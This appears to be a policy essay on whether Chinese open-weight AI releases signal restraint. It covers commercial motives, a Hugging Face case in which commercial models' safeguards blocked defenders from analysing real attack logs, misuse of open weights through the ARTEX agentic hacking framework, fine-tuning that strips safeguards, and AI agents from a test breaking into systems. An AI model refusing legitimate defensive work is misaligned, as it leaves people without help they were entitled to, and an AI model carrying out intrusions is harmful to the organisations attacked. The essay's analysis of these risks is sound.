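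Around the start of April, Alibaba released three closed models within three days, including Qwen3.6-Plus, but said it would keep publishing models in "developer-friendly sizes". *The open-source runway* (Jordamøn, 2026) links this shift toward closed models to Alibaba's goal of $100 billion in annual cloud revenue within five years. Free models had already brought developers to Alibaba, and many of them would later rent its computers for larger jobs. Keeping the best model closed gave these developers another reason to pay.

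Webster also thinks Alibaba most likely kept the weights of its strongest Qwen 3.6 model private for business reasons. Unlike the start-ups, Alibaba owns enough data centres to serve many customers itself and can sell them other services. But by mid-August it had published the weights of Qwen 3.8 Max. Like Moonshot, it asked outside companies that ran the model for a share of their revenue, so it could also earn money from customers it did not serve itself.

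In November 2026, Alibaba went back to withholding its best weights when it unveiled Qwen4-Max. The company said that the model beat Claude Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3.1 Pro on coding tests and that smaller versions would follow soon, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals*. It had also strengthened the model's security after a series of incidents raised concerns about open weights. Safety may therefore have influenced the decision, as may pressure from Chinese officials, who had discussed limits on advanced models with Alibaba in July. A rival government would struggle to separate these reasons from commercial motives.

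Alibaba and Meta both withheld the weights of their newest flagship models just as they claimed those models matched the world's best. The Indian Express' *What is the ‘Muse Wonder’ model* reports that Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, called the Muse Wonder pair "true frontier models". A company committed to spreading the strongest AI would have published these models first, whereas one that wanted to make money would sell them for as long as customers would pay and publish older or smaller models to attract developers.

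Self-interest can explain any decision, however, since a company might publish a model to gain users or close it to earn revenue. Testing the theory requires predicting which companies will publish. If it is right, start-ups with few chips and no cloud business should be the most open, and DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai mostly have been. ByteDance, a far larger company, keeps its Doubao models closed. But Tencent and Xiaomi are also large and regularly publish strong models, and Meta closed Muse Spark while it was still behind the leaders, so trailing them isn't enough to make a company publish.

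### What a self-interested release can still reveal

A signal can be informative even if the sender's motive is selfish, as when a used-car seller offers a warranty to make money. The releases may reveal something about what Beijing wants from AI. Chan (2026) testified to a US House committee that Chinese policymakers aim to use AI as a powerful general-purpose technology, and are not trying to achieve artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can. Publishing weights suits the goal of widespread use well because it quickly puts cheap models into factories and offices. A government with this goal should worry Washington less than one racing for a single decisive system. But the releases are only modest evidence for Chan's reading, because a government that wanted such a system but was behind would also gain from cheap models in its factories.

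Outsiders can check interests more easily than promises. American officials can't observe goodwill in Beijing, but they can estimate how many chips China has, how much its cloud companies earn abroad and whether its start-ups can serve their own customers. While the chip shortage lasts, they can reasonably expect at least some Chinese companies to keep releasing model weights. New leaders in Beijing might well abandon a promise, but they would still face the shortage.

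If scarce chips encourage Chinese companies to publish their models, American export controls help sustain the releases by keeping chips scarce. Washington's reassurance would then come mainly from China's weakness, which it could already see in the compute figures. The releases would provide access to the models, but little further reason to believe that a stronger China would show restraint.

### If the follower takes the lead

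Suppose a Chinese developer builds a model clearly better than any in America and has enough chips to serve the world, so it no longer needs other companies' computers to reach customers. Foreigners who once refused to use its API may accept it because no other model is as good. If the developer publishes the weights, competing hosts will drive down the price of its best product, and its American rivals, who learned little from K3, could learn a great deal from this model.

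Beijing would also lose some of its reasons for allowing open release. The United States would no longer have stronger models, so the Z.ai engineer's argument that publishing changes little would fail. Several Chinese experts told Webster that they expect the Americans to run into any extraordinary dangers first, which would give Beijing time to block a risky release. Webster, going by the consensus in Silicon Valley, puts the leading open Chinese models roughly six months behind the best American ones. If China took the lead, it would no longer have that warning.

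The leading American companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, generally keep their strongest models closed, although American laboratories released some open-weight models in response to R1. A Chinese company in the lead would face much the same incentives.

Some motives for open release could persist even if Chinese developers took the lead. Chinese chipmakers would still want popular models to run on their hardware, and officials would still want foreign countries to adopt Chinese standards. A Chinese company might also build the best model through better ideas while still short of chips. It would still have commercial reasons to release its weights, but its government would have stronger reasons than before to object.

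American officials should be equally careful about what they infer if the releases stop. Alibaba's decision to keep Qwen4-Max closed could mean that Beijing has begun to hoard AI, but it could just as easily mean that Alibaba wants to sell more cloud services.

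## The case that open release spreads too much danger to be a good signal

A company may also keep a model closed because it fears what strangers would do with it. Beijing may reassure Washington by letting Moonshot publish a model's weights, but North Korean hackers and criminal gangs can download the same files. A state that invites a rival's officers to inspect a missile base can choose who comes and send them home afterwards, but it can't choose who downloads public weights or take the files back.

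This is worse because a release is permanent. A rival can rely on its copy because the publisher can't take it back, but the publisher can't take back a criminal's copy either. OpenAI told NTIA that it had worked with Microsoft to disrupt state-linked hackers who were using GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4. It could do this because the hackers had to use its servers. OpenAI said it would have had no way to stop them if they had been running downloaded weights on their own hardware. NTIA also pointed out that these hackers had used closed models, so attackers might do so even when open ones are available.

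People who have the weights can remove a model's safeguards, sometimes by accident. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which well-meaning users weakened a model's safety training while adapting it for their own use, and standard tests often missed the change. A government that approves a release therefore can't assume the copies in circulation will behave like the version it approved.

Someone who accepts all this can still believe that releases reassure rivals. The objection is that releases do too much harm to justify the reassurance, and that the harm may fall on the country they were meant to reassure. If hackers use a Chinese model to break into American companies, officials in Washington are unlikely to welcome Beijing's decision to publish it.

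### Attacks that used a Chinese model

On 17 October 2026 a hacking group began using ARTEX, a program that lets a language model plan and carry out most of a break-in. ARTEX has no model of its own, and the group ran it mostly on DeepSeek. The American security company CrowdStrike calls the group Vapor Panda and links it to China. Over 11 days the group used ARTEX against more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries, including foreign ministries and telecommunications companies, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026). National Law Review's *VAPOR PANDA Using AI Pen Testing Platform to Enhance Hacking Speed* reports that the targets included 19 American organisations in fields such as defence, semiconductors and nuclear energy.

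The number of attacks that succeeded is less clear. CrowdStrike confirmed that the group was active inside nine organisations after breaking in. The company also told the news site CyberScoop that the group had compromised about 140 of its targets, according to The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026), but this figure includes cases in which CrowdStrike had only moderate confidence. The techniques were familiar, and a human operator still stepped in with instructions in Chinese, but the speed was new. A CrowdStrike executive said a hacker working by hand typically enters up to 40 commands an hour, whereas ARTEX could exceed 1,500.

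These attacks are weaker evidence against open weights than they appear. DeepSeek also sells access to its models through its own servers, and it is unclear from press accounts of the campaign whether the group downloaded the weights or rented the service. ARTEX can also run on models from Anthropic and OpenAI, as iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group* notes. And if Vapor Panda works for the Chinese state, it could presumably have obtained a Chinese model without a public release.

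The FBI has analysed ARTEX systems used by more than one group of attackers. In an alert dated 13 November, it said that Chinese models were the most common on those systems, with DeepSeek's Flash models well ahead of the rest. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* (2026) reports the bureau's explanation that the models are capable and cheap, and that it saw no safeguards hindering the attackers. Low prices and weak safeguards would attract hackers to a hosted service too, so the alert doesn't show how much the published weights contributed.

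Publication probably matters more to attackers without a government behind them. CrowdStrike thinks one person in China was probably responsible for ARTEX attacks on South Korean financial institutions. According to the FBI, the personal data of about 67,000 people was stolen in those attacks. In July, Palo Alto Networks researchers described another Chinese-speaking person, who had combined a DeepSeek model with Western ones to attack systems in Asia, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits*. Neither could have counted on a state laboratory to supply a model.

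The Taiwanese research firm TeamT5 found that hacking groups affiliated with the Chinese state had more than doubled their attacks since they began giving routine work to AI. NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say* adds that the researchers could not always tell which model a group had used. The before-and-after comparison also can't separate the effect of AI from other changes, such as new orders or more staff.

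When TeamT5 reported these findings in August, it had not recorded any attacks that used Kimi K3, which it believed was too expensive for hackers to run. A model that only governments and large companies can afford to run is closer to a message for governments alone. But this protection is likely to weaken, because other companies can rent out access to K3 and developers can use its answers to train smaller models that need far less hardware.

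ARTEX shows how little a publisher can do after a release. Its developer withdrew it on 8 October, saying it was meant for authorised security testing. Copies stayed in circulation, and researchers found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet in early November, according to NDTV Profit's *AI-Powered Hacking Threat* (2026). Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026) reports that Microsoft warned later that month that North Korean as well as Chinese state groups had started using it. Model weights are as easy to copy as ordinary software like ARTEX.

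Developers can monitor how people use a closed model, but they have no comparable way to notice misuse of a model that users have downloaded. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used the company's coding agent against about thirty organisations. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that the AI did an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. Keeping the model closed did not prevent the campaign, but Anthropic detected it on its own systems.

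### Laboratory tests and forecasts

The harm recorded so far is mostly hacking. Many people worry more about biological weapons, but the evidence for that risk comes from laboratory tests and forecasts.

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI researchers tried to make gpt-oss as dangerous as they could before the company released it in August 2025. They trained it further to maximise its abilities in biology and hacking. The resulting model still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company rated below its "High" level of danger in both fields. It may have been slightly more capable in biology than existing open-weight models, but not by enough to change what was possible.

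This test is better than asking the published model dangerous questions and counting its refusals, because it assumes that someone will remove the safeguards. But OpenAI was judging its own product, and it could try only the training methods it knew in 2025. If someone later finds a better method, OpenAI can't reverse the release.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, published in February 2026, reports a randomized trial in which 153 novices worked in a real laboratory on a series of tasks resembling parts of the work needed to make a virus. Some could use language models as well as the internet, while the others had only the internet. The series was completed by 5.2 percent of those with the models and 6.6 percent of those without them, a difference that was not significant.

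The people with language models did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. In a later analysis, the models made success on a typical task an estimated 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so they may not have helped at all. Only about nine people completed the whole series, too few to rule out a moderate effect. The participants also used models from mid-2025, and newer ones are more capable. The result is mildly reassuring about releases from that period but is weak evidence about a model published at the end of 2026.

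Tests show that AI models are rapidly getting better at hacking. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a March 2026 report by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre on a simulated attack against a company network. The best model of early 2026 completed nearly six times as many steps as the best model eighteen months earlier, and a full attempt cost about £65. No public model completed the whole attack. When British and American officials tested K3, an open-weight model, its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive operations. Nobody watches the network for intruders in simulations like these, so a model that succeeds in them may still fail against a well-defended target.

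The most serious warnings are predictions. The International AI Safety Report of January 2025, which Özcan and colleagues summarise, considered it highly likely that future models would significantly help motivated people with average expertise, in areas ranging from new pathogens to automated cyberattacks. Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, said in Hong Kong in November 2026 that models' hacking ability, and soon their biological ability, would reach a level "where it's actually possible to do harm", as Ding and Anderson reported for Bloomberg.

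Özcan and colleagues acknowledged in July 2025 that nobody had yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, but they refused to treat this as evidence of safety. Their caution has some force because a release cannot be undone, so the first convincing evidence of serious harm may come too late for the publisher to act. However, someone could use the same argument to oppose any release, however weak the model. Applying it sensibly requires some estimate of who would gain from a release and how soon they would have got a similar model anyway.

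### Whom withholding delays

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) offers a way to make this estimate, starting from the observation that withholding a model delays some people more than others. A foreign intelligence agency may be able to steal the weights, train its own model on the withheld model's answers or use another country's model. A volunteer who maintains widely used software has few of these options.

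Commey imagines a developer that already has a model useful for both attack and defence. Sophisticated attackers, such as state agencies, will look for a substitute if they can't get the model, while opportunistic attackers act mainly when access is cheap and easy. The defenders are a large, scattered group of software maintainers and organisations. The developer can keep the model behind a controlled service, give it to selected defenders before publishing it, publish it with safeguards, or publish it with almost none. Commey asks which policy is best for society, which may differ from what is best for the developer.

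If the developer withholds the model, each group waits a random time for a good enough substitute. Commey assumes that a group's chance of finding one, given that it has not already done so, stays constant over time. A group with rate λ then waits 1/λ years on average, and the probability that it still has no substitute after *t* years is e^(−λ*t*). Publication would have given it the model immediately. The expected capability that publication adds for that group, measured at time *t*, is therefore

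*C* = *q* × e^(−λ*t*)

where *q* is how useful the model is to the group. If the model is equally useful to everyone, publication adds most for those who would have waited longest.

Commey uses illustrative rates of 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders, which give average waits of about 1.05 and 1.43 years. If *q* is 1 for every group, then after one year publication has added about 0.39 for sophisticated attackers and 0.50 for defenders. Defenders gain more than sophisticated attackers, but opportunistic attackers, who would hardly ever find a substitute on their own, gain almost 1.

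Whether publication is worthwhile depends on what each group does with its gain. Leaving other benefits aside, publication comes out ahead at that date if

φ_D × *C*_D > φ_S × *C*_S + φ_O × *C*_O + *I*

On the left, φ_D is the value of one unit of capability to defenders (D). On the right, φ_S and φ_O are the harm that sophisticated attackers (S) and opportunistic attackers (O) do with one unit, and *I* is the expected irreversible losses.

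If every φ is 1, the left side is 0.50 and the right side is at least 1.39, so withholding is better. If opportunistic attackers are clumsy and do only a twentieth as much harm with each unit, the right side falls to about 0.44 plus *I*, and publication is better as long as *I* is below about 0.06. The defenders' advantage over sophisticated attackers is the same in both cases, so the difference comes from how much harm opportunists would do, which nobody has measured.

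Commey's full model adds up benefits and harms over time, giving less weight to later years, and subtracts a one-time penalty for irreversible losses. With his starting values, the best policy is to give selected defenders the AI model about 1.7 years before publishing it, though immediate publication with safeguards is only slightly worse. He then tried 2,048 combinations of values. Publication with safeguards was best in 43.6 percent of them, early access for defenders in 31.3 percent, a controlled service in 18.3 percent, and publication with almost no safeguards in 6.8 percent.

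These shares depend on the ranges Commey chose and are not probabilities. The controlled service's share rises from 7.7 to 32.3 percent as he widens the ranges. He also assumes that each group finds its substitute independently, which excludes a single leak that reaches everyone at once. The model is most useful for showing what someone has to believe to favour publication, and believing that the worst attackers will get the technology anyway is not enough.

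Commey doesn't discuss signals between states, but his formula suggests a problem with using open release as one. A rival great power has more ways to find a substitute than almost anyone else. If it would need three months on average to find one (a rate of 4), publication has added only 0.02 for it after a year, compared with almost 1 for the opportunists. Nearly all the new capability has therefore gone to opportunists, whom the release was not meant to reassure.

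The release that would most reassure a rival would also be among the most dangerous. A rival would gain much more from a model it could not match for years, but hardly anyone else could match that model either, so releasing it would give attackers everywhere something they could not otherwise have obtained.

### What defenders need

Security teams can reply that they are worse off when they can't use the best tools. Commey describes how, in July 2026, Hugging Face's security team investigated a break-in by AI agents from an OpenAI test. The team first tried to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events with leading models from commercial providers, but the models' safeguards treated the real attack code in the records as a sign of an attack and blocked the requests. The team finished the job by running GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from China's Z.ai, on its own machines, which also kept sensitive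 evidence away from outside companies.

The case shows that safeguards can hinder the people they are meant to protect, but it is a single incident with nothing to compare it to. Commey notes that nobody has measured how often such refusals happen or how long it takes to get an exception. Hugging Face itself recommended keeping safeguards on hosted models and having a vetted model ready for emergencies. Commey points out that such a model could run on the defender's own machines without being available to the public.

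Defenders outside the United States have a further reason to want open weights. The US order that took Anthropic's strongest models offline in June 2026 also cut off businesses and government users in allied countries. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend several precautions against another cut-off, including open-weight models, negotiated guarantees of access and shared regional computing. A hospital or ministry in such a country might reasonably accept some extra danger from hackers in return for a model that nobody can switch off.

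But access to a model is only the first step in defence. Someone has to check that a proposed repair works, distribute it and persuade thousands of organisations to install it, while an attacker needs only one organisation that hasn't installed it. Woodward and Rogoyski warn that AI may already be finding flaws faster than organisations can fix them. Many break-ins also exploit long-neglected security problems. When Vapor Panda attacked a Greek government body, the hackers used authentication keys from a 2022 file, which the body could have changed without a better model but probably hadn't.

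ARTEX does not hide its activity by default, which helps defenders. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre says that such tools "trade stealth for speed", though it expects that later ones may be quieter. For now, good monitoring may protect an organisation better than having its own copy of the model, provided someone can respond in time. Some attackers using ARTEX have gained privileged access in under three hours.

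Companies on both sides of this argument have money at stake. Commey notes that a developer with a closed model earns revenue by withholding it, whether or not this makes anyone safer. A developer that publishes its model may win users while others bear the harm from misuse. A rival government should therefore be wary when a company says a model is too dangerous to publish, even though the claim may be true.

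### Sharing less than the whole model

Developers have tried to limit the danger without keeping everything to themselves, for example by giving access only to vetted users. Ding and Anderson report that Anthropic kept its Mythos Preview model out of general release and offered it to selected organisations for defensive work. The company can watch for misuse and cut off anyone responsible. But officials in Beijing are unlikely to be among the chosen users, so they learn mainly that an American company has a model it considers too powerful to publish.

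A rival would learn more if its experts were allowed to test the model's abilities, though the owner could see every question and end their access at any time. The June 2026 order covered all foreigners, even those living in the United States, which shows how quickly a government can end such access. A rival therefore could not rely on vetted access for its own security.

Another option is to delay publication while defenders prepare. Z.ai carried out security reviews and warned organisations about weaknesses in their systems before publishing GLM-5.3 in August 2026. In 2019, OpenAI waited 264 days after announcing GPT-2 to publish its largest version. Commey shows that a delay helps only if defenders put protection in place before attackers find a substitute for the withheld model, so the length of the delay can be misleading. With his starting values, a one-year delay gives a representative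 defender about a 70 percent chance of being protected in time. If defenders are slow and attackers are quick, the chance can fall to 11 percent, and even an endless delay barely improves it.

A rival can check whether a developer publishes on the promised date, and a record of punctual releases should make the next promise more believable. But the rival still goes without the model until each release. A few months may not matter much if AI progress is slow, but if each system greatly speeds up work on the next, the leader could gain the advantage its rival fears before the release date.

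Developers can also remove dangerous abilities before they publish. Tencent reduced the hacking abilities of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November 2026, and Moonshot did something similar with K3.1 Pro, according to Ding and Anderson. One method is to leave material about cyberattacks out of a model's training. Xiaojian Li, the founder of the AI safety company Fangcun AI, told them that this was "a good balance between cost and effectiveness", though not perfect. Someone with enough skill and computing power may be able to train the missing abilities back in. A test like the one OpenAI ran on gpt-oss would show roughly how far they could get.

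As with K3.1 Pro, Washington cannot tell from Hy4's weights whether anyone in China has kept a more dangerous version. Charles Li, TeamT5's chief analyst, believes that Beijing increasingly sees hacking abilities as strategic assets, and the draft export controls are further evidence of this.

Özcan and colleagues propose a more general rule, under which developers would publish a model only after showing that it is safe enough. They point out that without common standards, one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous. A common standard could also make withholding less suspicious, because a rival would know in advance which models would be released. But developers following the rule would withhold the most powerful systems, which are the ones a rival fears. Each government would also need a way to check that the other was applying the standard honestly.

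Governments could also share test results without sharing the model. British and American officials published results for K3 before its weights came out, and a state could do the same for a system it never intends to release. Its rival would learn something about the withheld system that it couldn't learn by downloading a released one, while hackers would gain very little. Unless the rival's own experts could choose some of the tests, it would have to trust that the results were complete. Even then, it would not know whether other systems existed. The results might also alarm the rival, for example if they proved to Beijing that an American system could break into most networks.

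A state could instead share the flaws its AI finds. In July 2026 the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that passes such findings to American government agencies and operators of critical infrastructure. It has no role in reassuring China, but two rival states could set up a similar exchange with each other. An aggressive state would lose more than a peaceful one by telling a rival about a flaw in the rival's power grid, because it would give up a way to attack the grid. However, it could still report minor flaws and keep the most useful ones secret.

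## Would a state seeking a monopoly release the same models?

Publishing a model that a rival has already surpassed may let a state look peaceful while giving up little, as may telling the rival about minor flaws in the rival's power grid. To judge such a release by China, officials in Washington need to ask what China would lose by it if it were seeking a monopoly, and whether it would publish the model anyway. Scholars of international relations have studied this problem since the 1990s, mostly in the context of threats of war, and their reasoning applies to AI with some changes.

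### Four ways to pay for credibility

Governments can make a claim more believable by accepting a loss, or the risk of one, to support it. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two ways of doing so. Leaders can sink costs by spending money they can't get back, for example to mobilise troops. Or they can tie their hands with a public commitment that harms them only if they break it, because voters would then punish them. In Fearon's models, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal. They do better on average by tying their hands, even though this creates a higher initial risk of war.

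Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, credits Fearon with clarifying the difference between signalling and commitment, which scholars had often confused. A sunk cost can signal what a government already wants, whereas tying its hands commits it by changing what it will later find worth doing.

In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek (2020) added two more kinds of cost, based on when the sender incurs them and whether they depend on what it does afterwards. The sender incurs instalment costs later, whatever it does. It incurs reducible costs immediately but can offset some of them by keeping its word.

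| Kind of cost | When the sender pays | Does later conduct change the bill? | Example from the study of war | Nearest equivalent in open release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | At once | No | Building a nuclear base in an ally's territory | Publishing one model |
| Instalment | Later | No | Maintaining that base | Publishing one model after another |
| Tied hands | Later | Yes | A public threat that would embarrass a leader who backed down | Pledging to publish future models |
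| Reducible | At once | Yes | Bomb shelters, which pay off only if war comes | A deposit that the state recovers by publishing on time |

A single release is mostly a sunk cost. The state gives up sole use of the model for good, whatever it does next.

A run of releases looks more like a series of instalments, but a weak one. Quek distinguishes between instalments the sender can't avoid and instalments it might stop making, and he thinks the second kind may need the sender to tie its hands as well. Chinese releases are the second kind, because Beijing can forbid the next one whenever it likes. A pledge to continue would tie Beijing's hands if breaking it would hurt Beijing. A general promise to support open source hardly qualifies, since nobody could tell when Beijing had broken it.

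Quek also tested whether people find these signals convincing. In December 2017 he asked 1,707 American adults to read about an imaginary Country X that threatened war over territory. The threat's cost to X was nothing, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale, and participants rated how likely X was to carry it out. With sunk, instalment and tied-hands costs, the threat was more convincing than a costless one only when the cost was high. Only reducible costs made it more convincing even when they were low.

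These were ordinary people judging threats, and a defence ministry judging a reassurance might react differently. Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon, in *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, did find that members of the Israeli parliament respond to sunk costs and tied hands, as the public does. But people who call a signal credible may not act on it. In an earlier experiment by Quek, players in a bargaining game were as likely to give way without a sunk-cost signal as with one.

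### What a telling release would have to cost

Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, showed that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for the sake of cooperation. He applied this to Mikhail Gorbachev's efforts to reassure the West at the end of the Cold War. A state that publishes a powerful AI system also takes a risk, because its rival may use the system against it. If only a restrained state would accept that risk, the release gives the rival evidence that the state is restrained.

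Offensive realists doubt this can work. They hold that states have to assume the worst about each other, so even two peaceful states end up competing. Their critics reply that a peaceful state can always find a signal that gives up enough to be believed without being too risky to send. Yoder and Haynes (2020) tested Kydd's model in laboratory experiments and found strong support for the direction of the effects it predicts, with a caveat about how often the players cooperated.

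For a release to separate the two types of state completely, two conditions have to hold:

*C*_R ≤ *G*_R and *C*_M > *G*_M

Here *C* is what a state loses by releasing the model, *G* is what it gains if its rival believes the signal, R is the restrained state and M is the monopoly-seeker. The release must be worthwhile for the restrained state but not for the monopoly-seeker. The second condition is harder to meet because the monopoly-seeker probably gains more from being trusted. Both types gain peace, but the monopoly-seeker also gains time to finish building the system it means to use to dominate.

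Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose war lowers the payoff of either type of state by 10, and domination is worth 40 to the monopoly-seeker and nothing to the restrained state. The rival never attacks if it is reassured, but otherwise has a 50 percent chance of attacking before the other state gains its advantage. Publishing any model lowers the publisher's payoff by 2 because of lost sales and other inconvenience. The table gives each state's expected payoff, assuming the rival believes whatever signal it receives.

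| | Publishes nothing | Publishes a trailing model | Publishes the decisive system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrained state | −5 | −2 | −2 |
| Monopoly-seeking state | 15 | 38 | −2 |

The monopoly-seeker's expected payoff of 15 comes from an even chance of losing 10 in a war and an even chance of winning 40. Publishing a trailing model raises this to 38, because the state gives up 2 to avoid the war and can still win the 40 by dominating. The restrained state also gains from publishing the trailing model. Since both types would publish it, its release shouldn't reassure a sensible rival.

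The decisive system is different because a state that publishes it gives up the chance to dominate. The monopoly-seeker would get −2 from publishing instead of 15 from secrecy, so it keeps the system secret. The restrained state still publishes, because it prefers −2 to the −5 it would get from secrecy. A rival that sees this release can rule out that the state is seeking a monopoly.

However, a cost of 2 is far too low for a real system of that kind, because a restrained state would also have to consider what criminals and hostile governments might do with the weights. If those dangers raised its cost to 6, it too would keep the system to itself, and secrecy would no longer distinguish a state seeking a monopoly.

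The models that Chinese companies have published so far trailed the best American ones, so they belong much closer to the middle column.

### How far a release should move a rival

Real governments of either type are not so predictable, so a rival has to work with probabilities. Suppose there are 100 restrained governments and 100 monopoly-seeking ones, each deciding whether to let a company publish a strong model, and that 90 of the restrained governments and 70 of the monopoly-seekers allow it. A rival that sees a release is facing one of these 160 governments, 70 of which are monopoly-seekers. The chance that it faces a monopoly-seeker has fallen from 50 percent to 44 percent.

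Now suppose that the model is so valuable that only 10 of the 100 monopoly-seekers would let it go, while the restrained governments behave as before. The same observation then lowers the chance to 10 percent. In general, if *p* is the rival's initial estimate that it faces a monopoly-seeker, and *r*_M and *r*_R are the rates at which the two types publish, the new estimate is

*p* × *r*_M / (*p* × *r*_M + (1 − *p*) × *r*_R)

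The strength of a model release as evidence of restraint depends on how many times more likely a restrained government is to make it than a government seeking a monopoly. If every government of both kinds would release the model, the release is no evidence of restraint.

A suspicious rival needs much stronger evidence. If officials in Washington start out 80 percent sure that Beijing wants a monopoly, a release of the first kind lowers their estimate only to 76 percent. A release of the second kind lowers it to 31 percent, and many of them would still want to prepare for the worst.

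When both types usually publish, a rival learns more from a refusal than from a release. In the first example, 10 restrained governments and 30 monopoly-seekers keep the model closed, so a rival that sees a closed model should raise its estimate that the government seeks a monopoly from 50 to 75 percent. A government could therefore get little credit for allowing open release but draw considerable suspicion for stopping it. The reasonable level of suspicion depends on how often restrained governments keep models closed. If companies such as Alibaba often keep models closed for commercial reasons, the 10 should be much higher and a refusal would be weaker evidence.

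Repeated releases add little evidence beyond the first until the state's companies take the lead and its incentives change. The releases are not independent, because a state seeking a monopoly that lets its companies publish while they trail will allow the fifth release for the same reason as the first. If they were independent, and the chance of each release were 70 percent for a state seeking a monopoly and 90 percent for one that is not, five in a row would lower a rival's estimate that the state seeks a monopoly from 50 to 22 percent, and ten would lower it to 7 percent.

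Nobody knows the real rates, because only a few states have strong AI developers and none has yet revealed for certain whether it seeks a monopoly. The arithmetic is still useful for arguments between officials. Someone who finds the release of Kimi K3 very reassuring must believe that a monopoly-seeking China would probably have stopped it, and others can ask why they believe that.

### When the prize is domination

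Patell and Guest model a similar problem as a game between two states. State A knows whether it is restrained or aggressive, but State B doesn't. State A first chooses how costly a signal to send. State B sees the signal and decides whether to attack. If State B doesn't attack, State A gains a decisive strategic advantage and chooses whether to exploit it.

Sunk costs cannot separate the two types of State A in this game. Let *c* be the cost of war to each side and *V*_D the value of domination to the aggressive type. The restrained type will accept a signaling cost of up to *c* to avoid an attack. The aggressive type will accept up to *c* + *V*_D, because peace also gives it the chance to dominate. With the earlier values of *c* = 10 and *V*_D = 40, a signal would have to cost more than 50 to deter the aggressive type, but the restrained type will accept at most 10. Instalment costs fail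 for the same reason.

Reassurance about AI differs here from Fearon's account of threats. A country that mobilises its army still has to fight a dangerous war if the other side refuses to back down, so bluffing is risky. A state with a decisive advantage could attack at almost no risk, and nothing it gave up earlier would make it hesitate. Releasing a model that trails the frontier is a sacrifice of this kind. Moonshot gave up some exclusivity by publishing K3 in July 2026, but that loss would not make domination less attractive to Beijing if a Chinese laboratory built a decisive system in 2030.

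Tying hands works better because the state incurs the penalty only if it exploits its advantage. If the penalty is larger than *V*_D, even an aggressive State A will leave its rival alone. Both types then make the promise and keep it, so State B is safe even though it hasn't learned which type it faces.

Patell and Guest doubt that ordinary penalties could be this large. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, particularly if the United States profited. When a state cheats, other governments usually punish it in later dealings, but the power shift problem applies here too, because a state with overwhelming power could ignore the penalty. A pledge to keep publishing weights has the same problem if the only penalty for breaking it is a damaged reputation.

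The type shift problem, in which a sincere government later changes its mind, can undo even a large enough penalty. Suppose there is a chance *p* that a restrained State A turns aggressive by the time it has its advantage. If trampling would cost State B *V*_B, then by holding off State B expects to lose *p* × *V*_B, while attacking costs it *c*. It therefore holds off only if

*p* ≤ *c* / *V*_B

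If a state would lose 10 from war and 100 from being trampled, attacking looks worthwhile when the chance of being trampled is above 10 percent. No government could easily persuade another that the chance would stay below 10 percent over several years and a change of leadership.

These results all assume that State B is sure the advantage is coming. Patell and Guest think real governments are much less certain, which lowers the standard a signal has to meet. Suppose officials in Beijing see a 50 percent chance that a decisive advantage is possible at all, a 45 percent chance that the United States would gain it if it is possible, and a 50 percent chance that the United States would then use it against them. The product is about 11 percent, just above the 10 percent threshold. If an American release lowers the last figure to 44 percent, the product drops to just under 10 percent, and an attack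 no longer looks worthwhile.

Weak evidence can therefore matter, but only to a government whose estimate of the danger was already close to the level at which it would change its decision. It would make little difference to a government that put the danger at 40 percent, or to one that needed no reassurance because it put the danger at 2 percent.

### Showing restraint and sharing power

Patell and Guest do not discuss open-weight release, and they leave out measures that preserve an international balance of AI capabilities. They define restraint as leaving rivals alone despite having the power to trample them, so anything that prevents a state from gaining that power is a separate strategy.

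Open release belongs partly to that separate strategy. In the game, State A always gains its advantage if State B doesn't attack, whatever signal State A has sent. Publishing a trailing model fits this assumption because the state keeps its best system private, but publishing the decisive system would leave State A with no advantage to exploit in the last stage.

A release can thus be evidence of what a state wants, and it can also change what the state is able to do. Either can happen without the other. In the earlier example, suppose that the rival is certain to attack any state that publishes nothing. The monopoly-seeker would then lose 10 by withholding the decisive system and 2 by publishing it, so it would publish. The rival would learn nothing about the monopoly-seeker's intentions, but it would have the system, and it could worry less about those intentions as long as that system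 remained the best.

Conversely, officials might allow the release of a model that they expect to be decisive but that turns out to be ordinary. The release would hardly change the balance of power, yet the decision would be strong evidence of restraint. A rival can download the model and test it to judge its effect on the balance, but to judge intentions it has to find out what the other government believed about the model when it approved the release.

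Officials in Washington know little about what Beijing expected of K3. If Beijing saw it as another capable product that still trailed American models, allowing its release is weak evidence of how Beijing would treat a decisive system.

Sharing a decisive system wouldn't make two states equal, either, because one might have more chips or know better how to build the next system. Patell and Guest admit that the line between restraint and balance can depend on definitions. If a state has very powerful AI but verifiably prevents itself from turning that AI into strategic capabilities, one could say either that it is showing restraint or that it never had the advantage. A frightened rival would care less about the label than about how long the protection lasts.

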